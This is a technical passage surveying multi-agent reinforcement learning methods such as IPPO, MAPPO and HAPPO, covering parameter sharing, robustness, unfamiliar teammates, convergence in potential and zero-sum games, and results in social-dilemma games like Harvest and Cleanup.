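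Giving a shared network each agent's index should let it assign different actions to different agents, but it helped only a little. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, where an update to the shared weights that improves one agent's behaviour harms another's. A version that received the index but not the observation did better at Specialisation, and its agents' gradients hardly conflicted. Their own method, HyperMARL, uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the weights of each agent's policy from the agent's identity. The policy itself receives only the observation.

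They tested IPPO itself on two simulated tasks in which agents move around a plane. In both tasks, each agent receives its own reward, so these are not strictly shared-reward games.

- In Dispersion, four agents must each collect a different item. IPPO and MAPPO with separate networks found the best policy within 20 million steps. With one shared network and an index, both struggled, and MAPPO was still short of the optimum after 40 million. Enlarging the shared network did not close the gap.
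- In Navigation, agents move to goals that are the same, different or partly shared. With two or four agents, IPPO did about as well with a shared network as with separate ones, even when every agent had a different goal. Tessera and colleagues suggest that this is because agents earn rewards continuously as they approach a goal.

The number of roles can matter more than the number of agents. Tessera and colleagues also ran A2C, the unclipped method on which HAA2C builds, on a task where 15 or 30 agents must find the landmark of their own colour without seeing which colour they are. Scores closer to zero are better. With 30 agents and three colours, separate networks scored −415 and a shared network with an index scored −430. With 30 agents in five equal groups, separate networks scored −403 and the shared network −835. Separate networks avoided this drop in score without the agents updating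 in turn.

### Noise, faults and recovery

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained teams cope with conditions they did not train for. It compared MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic control and power grids. It did not include IPPO.

Li and colleagues applied 13 kinds of disturbance: six to agents' observations, six to their actions, and one to the physics of the environment. Some were small and affected every agent, while others were larger and affected only one. They measured robustness as the return during the disturbance, and resilience as the return after removing it, starting from the state in which it had left the team.

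Overall, the three algorithms did not differ significantly in either measure. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MAPPO and HAPPO's advantage to their centralised critic, but MADDPG also trains with centralised critics, so this can't be the whole explanation. Their explanation of MADDPG's advantage is more convincing. MADDPG adds noise to its actions throughout training, so its agents train with imperfect actions.

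The choice of settings had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm on 9 of the 18 tasks. Picking the best settings for each task raised the undisturbed return by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they reported. Still, they are large enough to warrant caution about any benchmark that runs HAPPO untuned. A stronger incentive to explore improved both MAPPO and HAPPO, which makes HAPPO's exploration settings a plausible cause of the foraging failures.

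Sharing parameters reduced all three measures on average. Li and colleagues explain that different points in a traffic or power network need different strategies, and that agents with the same policy also share its weaknesses. Sharing helped when agents were alike. In extra tests on three standard benchmarks, it improved results only on StarCraft. The average covers all the algorithms, including HAPPO, whose corrections assume separate networks, so it may exaggerate the harm that sharing does to MAPPO.

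### Playing with unfamiliar teammates

Agents that always train together can develop private conventions that fail with other teammates. LeRoy and Kolb tested IPPO for this problem in a game where two observers spot moving targets for two drones to chase. They compared IPPO, which gave each agent its own network, with shared PPO, which used one network for each type of agent. A third method rotated teammates during training, drawing them from agents that had learned with PPO, A2C or a deep Q-network.

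After training, LeRoy and Kolb replaced one agent in each episode with an agent trained by a different algorithm, double deep Q-learning. The table shows average rewards, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Usual teammates | One unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared PPO | −4.2 (24.7) | 6.0 (35.9) |
| IPPO | 125.1 (141.6) | 129.4 (153.7) |
| Rotating teammates | 153.4 (157.4) | 174.5 (180.3) |

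IPPO's performance did not drop when an unfamiliar teammate joined, which fits the suggestion that training with changing partners makes agents adaptable. LeRoy and Kolb also conclude that rotating teammates gave no significant advantage, because the standard deviations overlap. This test is invalid because the uncertainty in an average shrinks as the number of episodes grows. With more than about 100 independent episodes per method, a gap of 45 points would be significant. Rotation also used three times as many training steps in total. Shared PPO never learned the task, so its result is not evidence about the effect of unfamiliar teammates.

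A larger test gave the opposite result for IPPO. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) introduced a game in which two teams of five fight until one reaches 20 points. Each team has a mage, a warrior, a hunter, a rogue and a priest, with different abilities. IPPO with one shared recurrent network was the strongest of the six trained baselines. The researchers then replaced one of the IPPO team's five agents with an agent of the same class trained by another algorithm, and played each mixed team 1,800 times.

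Of the 25 possible replacements, 24 made the team worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. Four of them made the winning team lose more games than it won. The drop was larger when the new agent stood farther from its teammates, out of reach of their healing and protection. The other four agents kept their usual positions and did not adapt.

The game's lead developer, an expert player, controlled the mage alongside four IPPO agents and won two of three games, but rated trust in the agents at 1 on a scale of 1 to 7.

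Changing partners during training can't be enough to make IPPO adaptable, because the partners in this game also changed as they learned. One difference is that agents sharing a network have partners that run the same policy, whereas LeRoy and Kolb's agents learned alongside separate networks. The newer game also penalises poor positioning, and the team faces capable opponents. Hawili and colleagues' result is the more reliable of the two because it covers many replacements and far more games.

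### The benchmarks of 2026

New benchmarks still commonly include IPPO as a baseline, but often omit HAPPO. Hawili and colleagues tested recurrent and feedforward IPPO, two versions of MAPPO and two methods that learn action values in their game, but not HAPPO. Recurrent IPPO lost to all three scripted opponents after 40 million training steps, but won 579 of 600 games against them after 250 million. Its agents earned small rewards for actions such as useful healing, in addition to the reward for winning.

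Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) also left out HAPPO in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. They trained IPPO, MAPPO, IPPO with HyperMARL's hypernetwork, and a value-based method in a survival world where agents gather, craft and fight together. On the hardest setting, the best of the four earned 15% of the maximum reward after a billion steps and only 18% after three billion.

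Both benchmarks give agents different specialities. Kuba and colleagues designed HAPPO for teams like these, so its absence leaves open the important question of how well it would perform on these benchmarks.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) covers IPPO and MAPPO with separate networks on simulated robots. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), agents redistribute resources across a network of centres, and MAPPO finished with an average reward of −5.68 against IPPO's −17.81. MAPPO's final policy also gave the worst-served centre 31% better service. The centralised critic clearly helped in this task, whereas the two methods nearly tied on StarCraft.

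Few studies run HAPPO and IPPO on the same tasks. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues list HAPPO as a baseline only on simulated robots and IPPO only on other tasks. The main direct comparison is still in the paper by Kuba and colleagues that introduced HAPPO, and its IPPO agents shared a network.

### What updating in turn adds

The HyperMARL experiments include a control that the developers' humanoid test lacked, in which each agent has a different policy and all agents update simultaneously. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues compared HyperMARL with HAPPO and MAPPO on four simulated robots, testing MAPPO with both shared and separate networks. HyperMARL uses MAPPO's centralised critic and updates all the agents at once.

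On the humanoid, HyperMARL clearly beat MAPPO with a shared network and matched the methods with separate networks, including HAPPO. It had the highest average score on three of the four robots, after leaving out the best and worst runs. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues tuned HyperMARL's clipping range, choosing three-quarters of HAPPO's value each time, but kept HAPPO at its developers' settings, so the small differences in score are weak evidence of which method is better. The humanoid result does show that agents with different policies can learn to walk without updating in turn, so HAPPO's large win over MAPPO there probably came from MAPPO's shared network.

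When Wang and colleagues tested HAPPO and MAPPO in football with separate networks for each agent, HAPPO scored slightly more goals. This gives some support for updating agents in turn, though HAPPO scored far fewer goals than A2PO.

The evidence for separate policies is stronger than the evidence for updating agents in turn, but the benefit depends on the task. Separate policies helped when agents needed distinct roles, as in Dispersion, the five-colour task and the humanoid. They hurt in the Synchronisation game, where every agent had to do the same thing, and may have hurt in foraging, where agents rarely found a reward to learn from. MAPPO with separate networks is therefore the right baseline for HAPPO on teams with distinct roles. HAPPO's theoretical guarantee is a reason to try it, but independent tests have not yet shown a large or consistent gain from updating agents in turn, which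 can double or triple the training time on small, fast simulators.

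## Updating in turn when interests conflict

HAPPO's guarantee depends on every agent raising the same joint return. In a mixed-motive game each agent has its own return, so anyone using HAPPO there must first choose among three objectives for its updates.

| Use of HAPPO | Each agent maximises | Critics | What cannot fall under exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | The total of all the agents' rewards | One | Total welfare |
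| Own rewards | Its own return | One per agent | No agent's return, in general, is safe |
| Within a team | Its team's return | One per team | The team's return, while the opponents keep their policies |

Zhong and colleagues used the sum of the agents' rewards in the particle environments and hid the individual rewards from the agents. This makes the game a shared-reward game, so all of HAPPO's theory applies, but it also changes the problem. The designer needs access to everyone's rewards, and doubling the scale of one agent's reward doubles its weight in the sum. The sum doesn't reflect how reward is divided among the agents, so an outcome that gives 10 to one agent and 0 to another ranks above one that gives 4 to each.

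When each agent has its own reward, the agents still update in a random order and correct for the policy changes of those that updated before them, but each uses its own critic and pursues its own return. This leaves the game unchanged, but the guarantee of monotonic improvement no longer holds.

### What remains of the decomposition lemma

Kuba and colleagues state the advantage decomposition lemma for cooperative games, but its proof is a telescoping sum in which no step requires a shared reward. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2020) defines a separate advantage $A_i(s,a)$ for each agent $i$, based on that agent's own rewards and the joint action. The lemma holds for each of these:

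$$A_i(s,a) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_i^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m)$$

Here $A_i^m$ is the amount that agent $m$'s action adds to agent $i$'s advantage, given the actions of the agents before $m$. The correction for predecessors also carries over, because reweighting data by probability ratios works for any reward.

The lower bound on the return carries over too. Applying the single-agent bound to the joint policy, with agent $i$'s reward in place of the shared one, gives

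$$J_i(\bar\pi) \ge J_i(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\left[L_i^m - C_i D_m\right]$$

where $L_i^m$ is the predicted effect of agent $m$'s change on agent $i$'s return. In a shared-reward game, $L_i^m$ is the same for every $i$, so when agent $m$ makes its own term non-negative it does so for everyone. With separate rewards, agent $m$ looks only at $L_m^m$. Agent $i$ controls one of the $n$ terms in its own bound, and the other agents can make the rest as negative as they like.

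### The Prisoner's Dilemma

*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) describes two-player games of this kind with four payoffs. Each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. With $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

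Suppose both agents cooperate half the time, which earns each of them 2.25 on average. Agent 1 updates first, and the table shows what each agent's defection adds to each advantage.

| | Agent 1 defects | Agent 2 then defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on agent 1's return | +0.75 | −2.00 | −1.25 |
| Effect on agent 2's return | −1.75 | +0.50 | −1.25 |
| Effect on the sum | −1.00 | −1.50 | −2.50 |

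Each row adds up correctly, as the lemma implies. Each agent gains from its own defection but loses more from the other's, and both finish with a payoff of 1.

The update order makes no difference. Defecting yields a reward 2 higher than cooperating if the other agent cooperates and 1 higher if it defects, so it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Agent 2 therefore defects even though HAPPO's correction accurately accounts for agent 1's new policy in agent 2's update.

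With summed rewards, the same two actions look bad to both agents, as the last row shows. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 1 to the total when the other agent cooperates and 3 when it defects, so both learn to cooperate under either update order.

This works because $2R > T + S > 2P$, which is not true of every Prisoner's Dilemma. If $T$ were 7, the total would be highest when one agent exploits the other (7, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation). Agents maximising the sum would then have to settle which of them defects, as in the doorway problem. If both cooperated 90% of the time, simultaneous best responses would make both defect, and the total would fall to 2.

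Cooperation learned from summed rewards is also fragile after training. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 against an opponent that maximises its own reward, and its training gave it no incentive to respond.

### The Stag Hunt

In the version of the Stag Hunt used here, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Suppose each hunts stag with probability 0.6. A hunter maximising its own reward expects $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so both switch to hare. If they maximise their total reward instead, the expected total is $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 3 = 6$ when a hunter chooses stag and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 6 = 4.2$ when it chooses hare, so both switch to stag.

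When each agent receives its own reward, hunting the stag is better only if the partner hunts it more than 75% of the time. Summing the rewards halves this threshold to 37.5%, because each agent then also counts its partner's loss from hunting alone. Agents that start by choosing at random therefore learn to hunt the stag with summed rewards and the hare with their own.

Summing the hunters' rewards doesn't remove the poor equilibrium. If both hunters always go for hare, the total is 6, and one hunter switching alone lowers it to 3. Agents that start with less than a 37.5% chance of hunting stag still end up hunting hare. This is consistent with HAPPO's guarantee, because the total never falls along the way.

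The update order can matter here when the hunters start on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose hunter 1 hunts stag 70% of the time and hunter 2 80% of the time, and each maximises its own reward. If they make best responses simultaneously, hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare, and then they keep swapping. If they respond in turn and hunter 1 goes first, both hunt stag and earn 4. If hunter 2 goes first, both hunt hare and earn 3. HAPPO randomises the order, so the outcome depends on which hunter is drawn to go first in the first update.

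### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, the swerver gets 1 and the other driver gets 4. Suppose each swerves with probability 0.8. Going straight has an expected payoff of $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ and swerving $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$, so each driver's best response is to go straight.

| | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return | Total |
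|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.72 | 2.72 | 5.44 |
| Own rewards, simultaneous best responses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own rewards, after agent 1 updates | 3.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Own rewards, after agent 2 then updates | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Summed rewards, either order | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

When the drivers update at the same time, they crash. Updating in turn prevents the crash, because agent 2 responds to agent 1's new policy of always going straight, and swerving returns 1 while crashing returns 0. Sequential updating has the same benefit in cooperative games, but here it leaves one agent worse off. Agent 2's own update raises its return from 0.80 to 1, which is still far below the 2.72 it had at the start of the round. The agents' total return also falls.

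Going first is therefore an advantage. Randomising the order makes the game fair only before the draw. Once agent 1 goes straight and agent 2 swerves, neither can gain by changing alone, so agent 2 doesn't get the better outcome even if a later draw puts it first.

Smaller steps delay the conflict. If both drivers swerve with the same probability $q$, each earns $5q - 2q^2$, which falls as $q$ falls. Going straight is the better choice while $q$ is above 0.5, so both drivers gradually swerve less until $q$ reaches 0.5. Their return falls at every step, from 2.72 to 2, whether they update together or in turn. At that point, agents that update in turn break the tie as in the doorway example, and one ends up going straight while the other swerves.

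An alternative is to look for a step that is stable for all agents. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (2021) first lets each agent find the direction that improves its own payoff and predicts where those steps would lead. It then searches for a stable joint policy between the current and predicted policies. A stable outcome can still be a bad one, such as mutual defection.

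### Games with a common potential

All three games are potential games, which explains where own-reward learners end up. When one agent alone changes its action, its payoff changes by the same amount as a single function common to all agents, the potential. The table compares the potential with the total. Only differences in the potential matter, so its zero point is arbitrary.

| Game | Total if both cooperate | Total if one does | Total if neither does | Potential if both cooperate | Potential if one does | Potential if neither does |
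|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chicken | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Cooperate" means hunting stag in the Stag Hunt and swerving in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent to defect gains 2 and the second gains 1, so the potential rises from 0 to 2 to 3. It peaks at mutual defection, where the agents' total payoff is lowest. In the Stag Hunt, the potential peaks when both agents hunt stag and when both hunt hare, and the second peak is higher. In Chicken, it peaks when exactly one driver swerves, so the game has the same structure as the doorway game.

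In a one-state potential game, agents that maximise their own rewards behave as if they shared a reward equal to the potential. HAPPO's monotonic improvement theorem for exact updates therefore applies to the potential, not to the agents' total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both agents start by cooperating half the time, the potential rises from 1.75 to 2.5 to 3 as they update in turn, while their total reward falls from 4.5 to 3.5 to 2.

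Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the idea to games with many states. A Markov potential game has, for each state $s$, a function $\Phi_s$ of the joint policy. If any single agent $i$ changes its policy, and so turns the joint policy $\pi$ into $\pi'$, then

$$U_i(s, \pi') - U_i(s, \pi) = \Phi_s(\pi') - \Phi_s(\pi)$$

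where $U_i(s, \pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$. Shared-reward games belong to this class, with the joint return as the potential.

A game can have a potential in every state without being a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states. Agent A receives 2 in one state and nothing in the other, agent B receives the reverse, and the state changes whenever the agents choose different actions. The rewards within each state don't depend on the agents' actions, so the agents have no conflict over immediate rewards. But A wants to stay in the state that B wants to leave, and no pair of deterministic policies is stable.

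A game is a Markov potential game if every state has a potential and the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next. An environment in which agents use up a shared resource doesn't meet this condition, so it might not be one.

### Convergence without taking turns

Agents in a Markov potential game can reach an equilibrium with simultaneous updates if their steps are small. The gradient of each agent's return with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of the potential $\Phi$ with respect to that policy, so agents that each follow their own gradient together perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$. At a stationary point, no agent has a direction that improves its return. With the other agents' policies fixed, this means each agent's policy is already optimal, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

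The results below say how long this takes to reach an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing alone. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to PPO's clipping range.)

| Result | Method | What the agents know | Cost grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Policy gradient | Exact gradients | $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Policy gradient | Sampled gradients | $1/\epsilon^6$ iterations |
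| Ding and colleagues | Policy gradient, modified | Exact gradients | $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations |
| Ding and colleagues | Policy gradient, modified | Samples and a linear approximation | $1/\epsilon^5$ samples |
| Sun and colleagues | Natural policy gradient | Exact values | $1/\epsilon$ iterations |

Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the work required by 64 with the sampled gradients of Leonardos and colleagues, but by 2 with exact natural gradients. Natural policy gradient, like trust-region methods, rescales each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

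Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed the explicit dependence on the number of states from the iteration count. The ordinary gradient is weighted by how often the agents visit each state, so policies change slowly in rarely visited states. In their version, each agent maximises its expected action value in every state, minus a penalty on the squared distance from its old policy. This resembles HAPPO's exact procedure, which penalises divergence, except that all the agents update simultaneously.

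These theorems have limits. Leonardos and colleagues' bound shows only that some joint policy visited during training is an approximate equilibrium, not necessarily the last one. Their iteration count also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is 10 billion at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the final policies converge if the steps are small enough, but doesn't bound how long this takes.

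Their experiment suggests that much larger steps can work. Eight agents chose among four locations and earned more by crowding together, but if more than half chose the same location, the game moved to a bad state with lower rewards. The agents could leave it only by spreading out two to a location. In all ten runs, they learned to split evenly between the two best locations and to spread out in the bad state. The learning rate was 0.0001, thousands of times the value the theorem requires. At 0.001, training didn't consistently converge, which fits the earlier finding that simultaneous updates fail once steps get too large.

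None of these results guarantees that the equilibrium is good. Leonardos and colleagues leave open how much worse than the social optimum it can be, a ratio called the price of anarchy. They prove convergence only to a stationary point of the potential, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma even the potential's maximum is the worst outcome for the group. The results also concern independent gradient steps, so they don't show that HAPPO would converge if each agent used its own reward in games with many states, where agents that update later in a round rely on advantages from before it began.

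### Taking turns against an opponent

In a zero-sum game, the rewards always sum to zero, so agents trained on the sum have nothing to learn. Training each agent on its own reward is the only sensible choice, and guaranteeing improvement for everyone is impossible, because whatever one agent gains the other loses.

Full best responses don't settle, whether players update in turn or at the same time. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so after any pair of definite choices the loser wants to switch. But with gradient steps, the order makes a clear difference, as Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) show in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*.

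Their simplest example resembles the cooperative product game, but with opposed interests. Agent 1 chooses a number $x$ and earns $xy$, and agent 2 chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. With step size $\eta$, agent 1 moves to $x + \eta y$. If the agents update simultaneously, agent 2 moves to $y - \eta x$, and a little algebra gives

$$(x^2 + y^2)_{\text{new}} = (1 + \eta^2)\,(x^2 + y^2)_{\text{old}}$$

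The distance from equilibrium grows at every step, however small $\eta$ is, because the agents' combined step is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to their current position. They move along a tangent to their current circle around the equilibrium, so they land outside it.

If they alternate, agent 2 responds to agent 1's new number, which turns the step back inwards. The quantity

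$$x^2 + y^2 + \eta xy$$

then never changes, and for $\eta$ below 2 this keeps the agents on an ellipse around the equilibrium. (Bailey and colleagues' condition also allows $\eta = 2$, but there the ellipse opens into a pair of lines and the numbers grow without limit.) Starting from $x = 40$ and $y = 0$ with $\eta = 0.5$, the distances are as follows.

| Updates by each agent | Simultaneous: distance from equilibrium | Alternating: distance from equilibrium |
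|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 46.1 |
| 5 | 69.9 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 122.1 | 39.1 |

The alternating agents stay at a distance of between 35.8 and 46.2 from the equilibrium. Bailey and colleagues prove that the strategies cycle, returning infinitely often to near where they began. So alternating updates keep the strategies bounded here, whereas in a cooperative game they raise the return.

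Alternation also limits an agent's regret, the extra payoff it would have earned by playing one fixed strategy throughout. With alternating gradient steps, its total regret is at most the squared distance between its starting strategy and the fixed one, divided by $\eta$, however long the game lasts and however the opponent behaves. Its average regret therefore shrinks to zero as the game continues.

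Strategies in most games are probabilities, which can't grow without limit. For this constrained case, Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022) prove in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* that the average regret after $K$ iterations is at most proportional to $K^{-2/3}$ with alternating updates, compared with $K^{-1/2}$ with simultaneous updates. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.0001 and 0.001 after a million iterations.

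These theorems cover plain gradient-type steps in two-player games whose payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so they don't extend to clipped updates of neural networks. Other methods converge in zero-sum Markov games. Ding and colleagues prove that one optimistic gradient method, in which agents partly anticipate the next gradient, reaches an approximate equilibrium in both two-player zero-sum games and shared-reward games, even if the agents don't know which kind they are playing. Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023) prove convergence for two opponents that learn by different rules, if the discount factor is small enough, in *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*. "Heterogeneous" there refers to the learning rules, not the agents' roles.

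### HAPPO inside a team

Many conflicts are between teams, as in football, where teammates share a reward and the two teams' rewards sum to zero. If the opponents keep their policies fixed, they are part of the environment, so the learning team plays a shared-reward game and HAPPO's lemma and guarantee apply to its return. The lemma and guarantee stop applying when the opponents learn too, because an opponent's update can lower the team's return, just as agent 1's update hurt agent 2 in Chicken.

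Training schemes for team games often freeze one side while the other learns. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) trains one side against opponents drawn at random from a population of earlier policies. When the learning side's score, based on wins and draws, passes a threshold, its current policy joins the population and the other side starts to train. *VolleyBots* (2025), a simulator of drone volleyball, uses MAPPO to train teams of three or six. In its self-play version, both teams use the same networks, so the opponent changes with every update.

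The drone simulator also uses policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a more systematic scheme in which each team keeps a growing set of policies. The algorithm repeatedly computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to those sets, trains a best response to the opponents' mixture of policies, and adds it to the set. A method such as HAPPO can be used to train the best response.

In *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce H-PSRO, which gives teammates separate policies and optimises them one after another. They prove that these sequential updates never lower the team's reward. H-PSRO replaces Team PSRO, in which teammates share one policy.

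They show the weakness of sharing with a team version of rock-paper-scissors. Each team has two players, who each choose $a$ or $b$. If the first player chooses $b$, the team plays scissors. If both choose $a$, it plays rock, and if only the second player chooses $b$, it plays paper. A shared policy that chooses $a$ with probability $x$ plays rock with probability $x^2$, paper with probability $x(1-x)$ and scissors with probability $1-x$. Against a team that always plays rock, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, its expected payoff is

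$$x(1-x) - (1-x) = -(1-x)^2$$

Against a team that plays rock, the best a team with a shared policy can do is $x = 1$, which means playing rock too and drawing. Team PSRO therefore stops with both teams playing rock, although a team with separate policies could play paper and win every time.

Separate policies are enough to solve this example. From rock, the second player only has to switch to $b$, which it would also do under simultaneous updates. H-PSRO converged in matrix games that the shared-policy method couldn't solve and did better on larger benchmarks, but these comparisons, like most tests of HAPPO, change both policy sharing and update order.

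Updating in turn also doesn't guarantee the best response that PSRO calls for. Suppose both players in a team always choose $b$, so the team plays scissors, and the opponents also play scissors. Rock would win, but the team plays rock only if both players switch to $a$. If the first player switches alone, the team plays paper and loses, and if the second switches alone, nothing changes. Updating in turn never lowers the team's return, but here it leaves the team at a draw. Players that start by choosing at random avoid this, because the second player learns to choose $a$, and then the first player does too.

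## Results in mixed-motive games

In the Stag Hunt or Chicken, an agent cooperates by choosing one action. In sequential social dilemmas, which have many states, it has to learn how to cooperate, for instance by leaving enough of a crop to grow back, and the benefit may come hundreds of steps later. IPPO's results in these games depend heavily on whose reward each agent maximises.

### Harvest and Cleanup

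*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents fast versions of nine mixed-motive games. In its Harvest game, seven agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. A picked apple grows back only if other apples remain within two tiles.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
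| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the full reward of 1, while all seven agents lose the apples that would have grown there. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard, but only while a nearby river is clean enough. After the first 50 steps, one more river tile becomes polluted with probability 0.5 at each step. Agents can clean the river, but they earn nothing for it. If $d$ is the polluted share of the river, an apple grows with probability

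$$P = P_{\max}\cdot\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{d_{\text{stop}} - d}{d_{\text{stop}} - d_{\text{full}}}\right)\right)$$

Growth is fastest when $d$ is at or below $d_{\text{full}}$ and stops when it reaches $d_{\text{stop}}$. For example, if $d_{\text{full}}$ is 0, $d_{\text{stop}}$ is 40% and the maximum rate is 0.05, the rate falls to 0.025 when the river is 20% polluted. Cleanup requires at least one agent to do work that earns no reward, whereas in Harvest all agents must show restraint.

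Du and colleagues describe checking whether a game is a dilemma by comparing the long-term returns of cooperative and defecting policies, as one compares payoffs in a matrix game. With many agents, everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, but agents must also have a reason to defect. The reason is called "fear" if defecting gives a higher return than cooperating when few others cooperate, and "greed" if it does so when many others cooperate.

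Guo and colleagues mixed agents that had learned from the group's total reward with agents that had learned from their own rewards, and averaged the returns over 30 episodes. In Harvest, the motive to defect was fear. In the open version of the game, a single defector could do severe harm by eating the last apple in each patch. In Cleanup, apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, and the motive to defect was greed, because an agent earned more by just eating once enough others were cleaning.

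### Measuring cooperation

The total return does not show how the agents divide it, so some studies also measure inequality. One measure is the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group earns everything. Another is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the agents' returns divided by their mean, which ranges from 0 to 1.73 for three agents.

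Guo and colleagues measure sustainability by counting the apples left on the map in Harvest and the cleaned river tiles in Cleanup. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) instead plots cumulative reward over an episode. A nearly straight line means that the agents are still harvesting at the same rate at the end.

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. Agents that eat all the apples at the same speed are perfectly equal, and every method tested in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reached high equality in Harvest. A map full of apples can mean that the agents are too reluctant to eat. A harvest can also last without restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier Harvest experiments in which agents eventually learned to keep rivals out of play with the beam, leaving fewer agents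 to eat the apples.

### IPPO with own and common rewards

Guo and colleagues trained IPPO agents on their own rewards, on the total reward of the group, and on mixtures of the two. In a mixture, each agent passes part of every reward it earns to the others. The table gives average returns and standard deviations. Its columns show how much another agent's reward counts relative to an agent's own.

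| Game | 0 (own reward) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest, closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest, partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 |
| Cleanup | 0 ± 0 | 1,260 ± 87 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Cooperative mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
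| Gift refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |

In the closed version of Harvest, the apples grow in two rooms, each with one entrance that an agent can defend. The partnership version has two entrances per room. In the mining game, agents can mine iron alone for a reward of 1 or gold together for a reward of 8 each. In gift refinement, a token triples when an agent gives it away.

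IPPO agents that maximised their own rewards earned the least in every game. They earned nothing in Cleanup, and in open Harvest they earned about a sixth of what IPPO agents earned with a common reward. Their outcomes hardly varied within each game.

A common reward worked best in Harvest and gift refinement, but not in Cleanup. In Cleanup, agents did best when others' rewards counted half as much as their own, which for seven agents means keeping 25% of each reward and passing 12.5% to each of the others. These agents cleaned about as many tiles as agents with a common reward (107 against 110) but earned almost twice as much. Guo and colleagues explain that a common reward makes credit assignment harder and lets an agent benefit from the others' work without contributing. Training agents to maximise the total reward therefore does not always produce the highest total. The standard deviations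 need some caution because the published IPPO settings for Cleanup list a single random seed, so it is unclear how many runs the figures cover.

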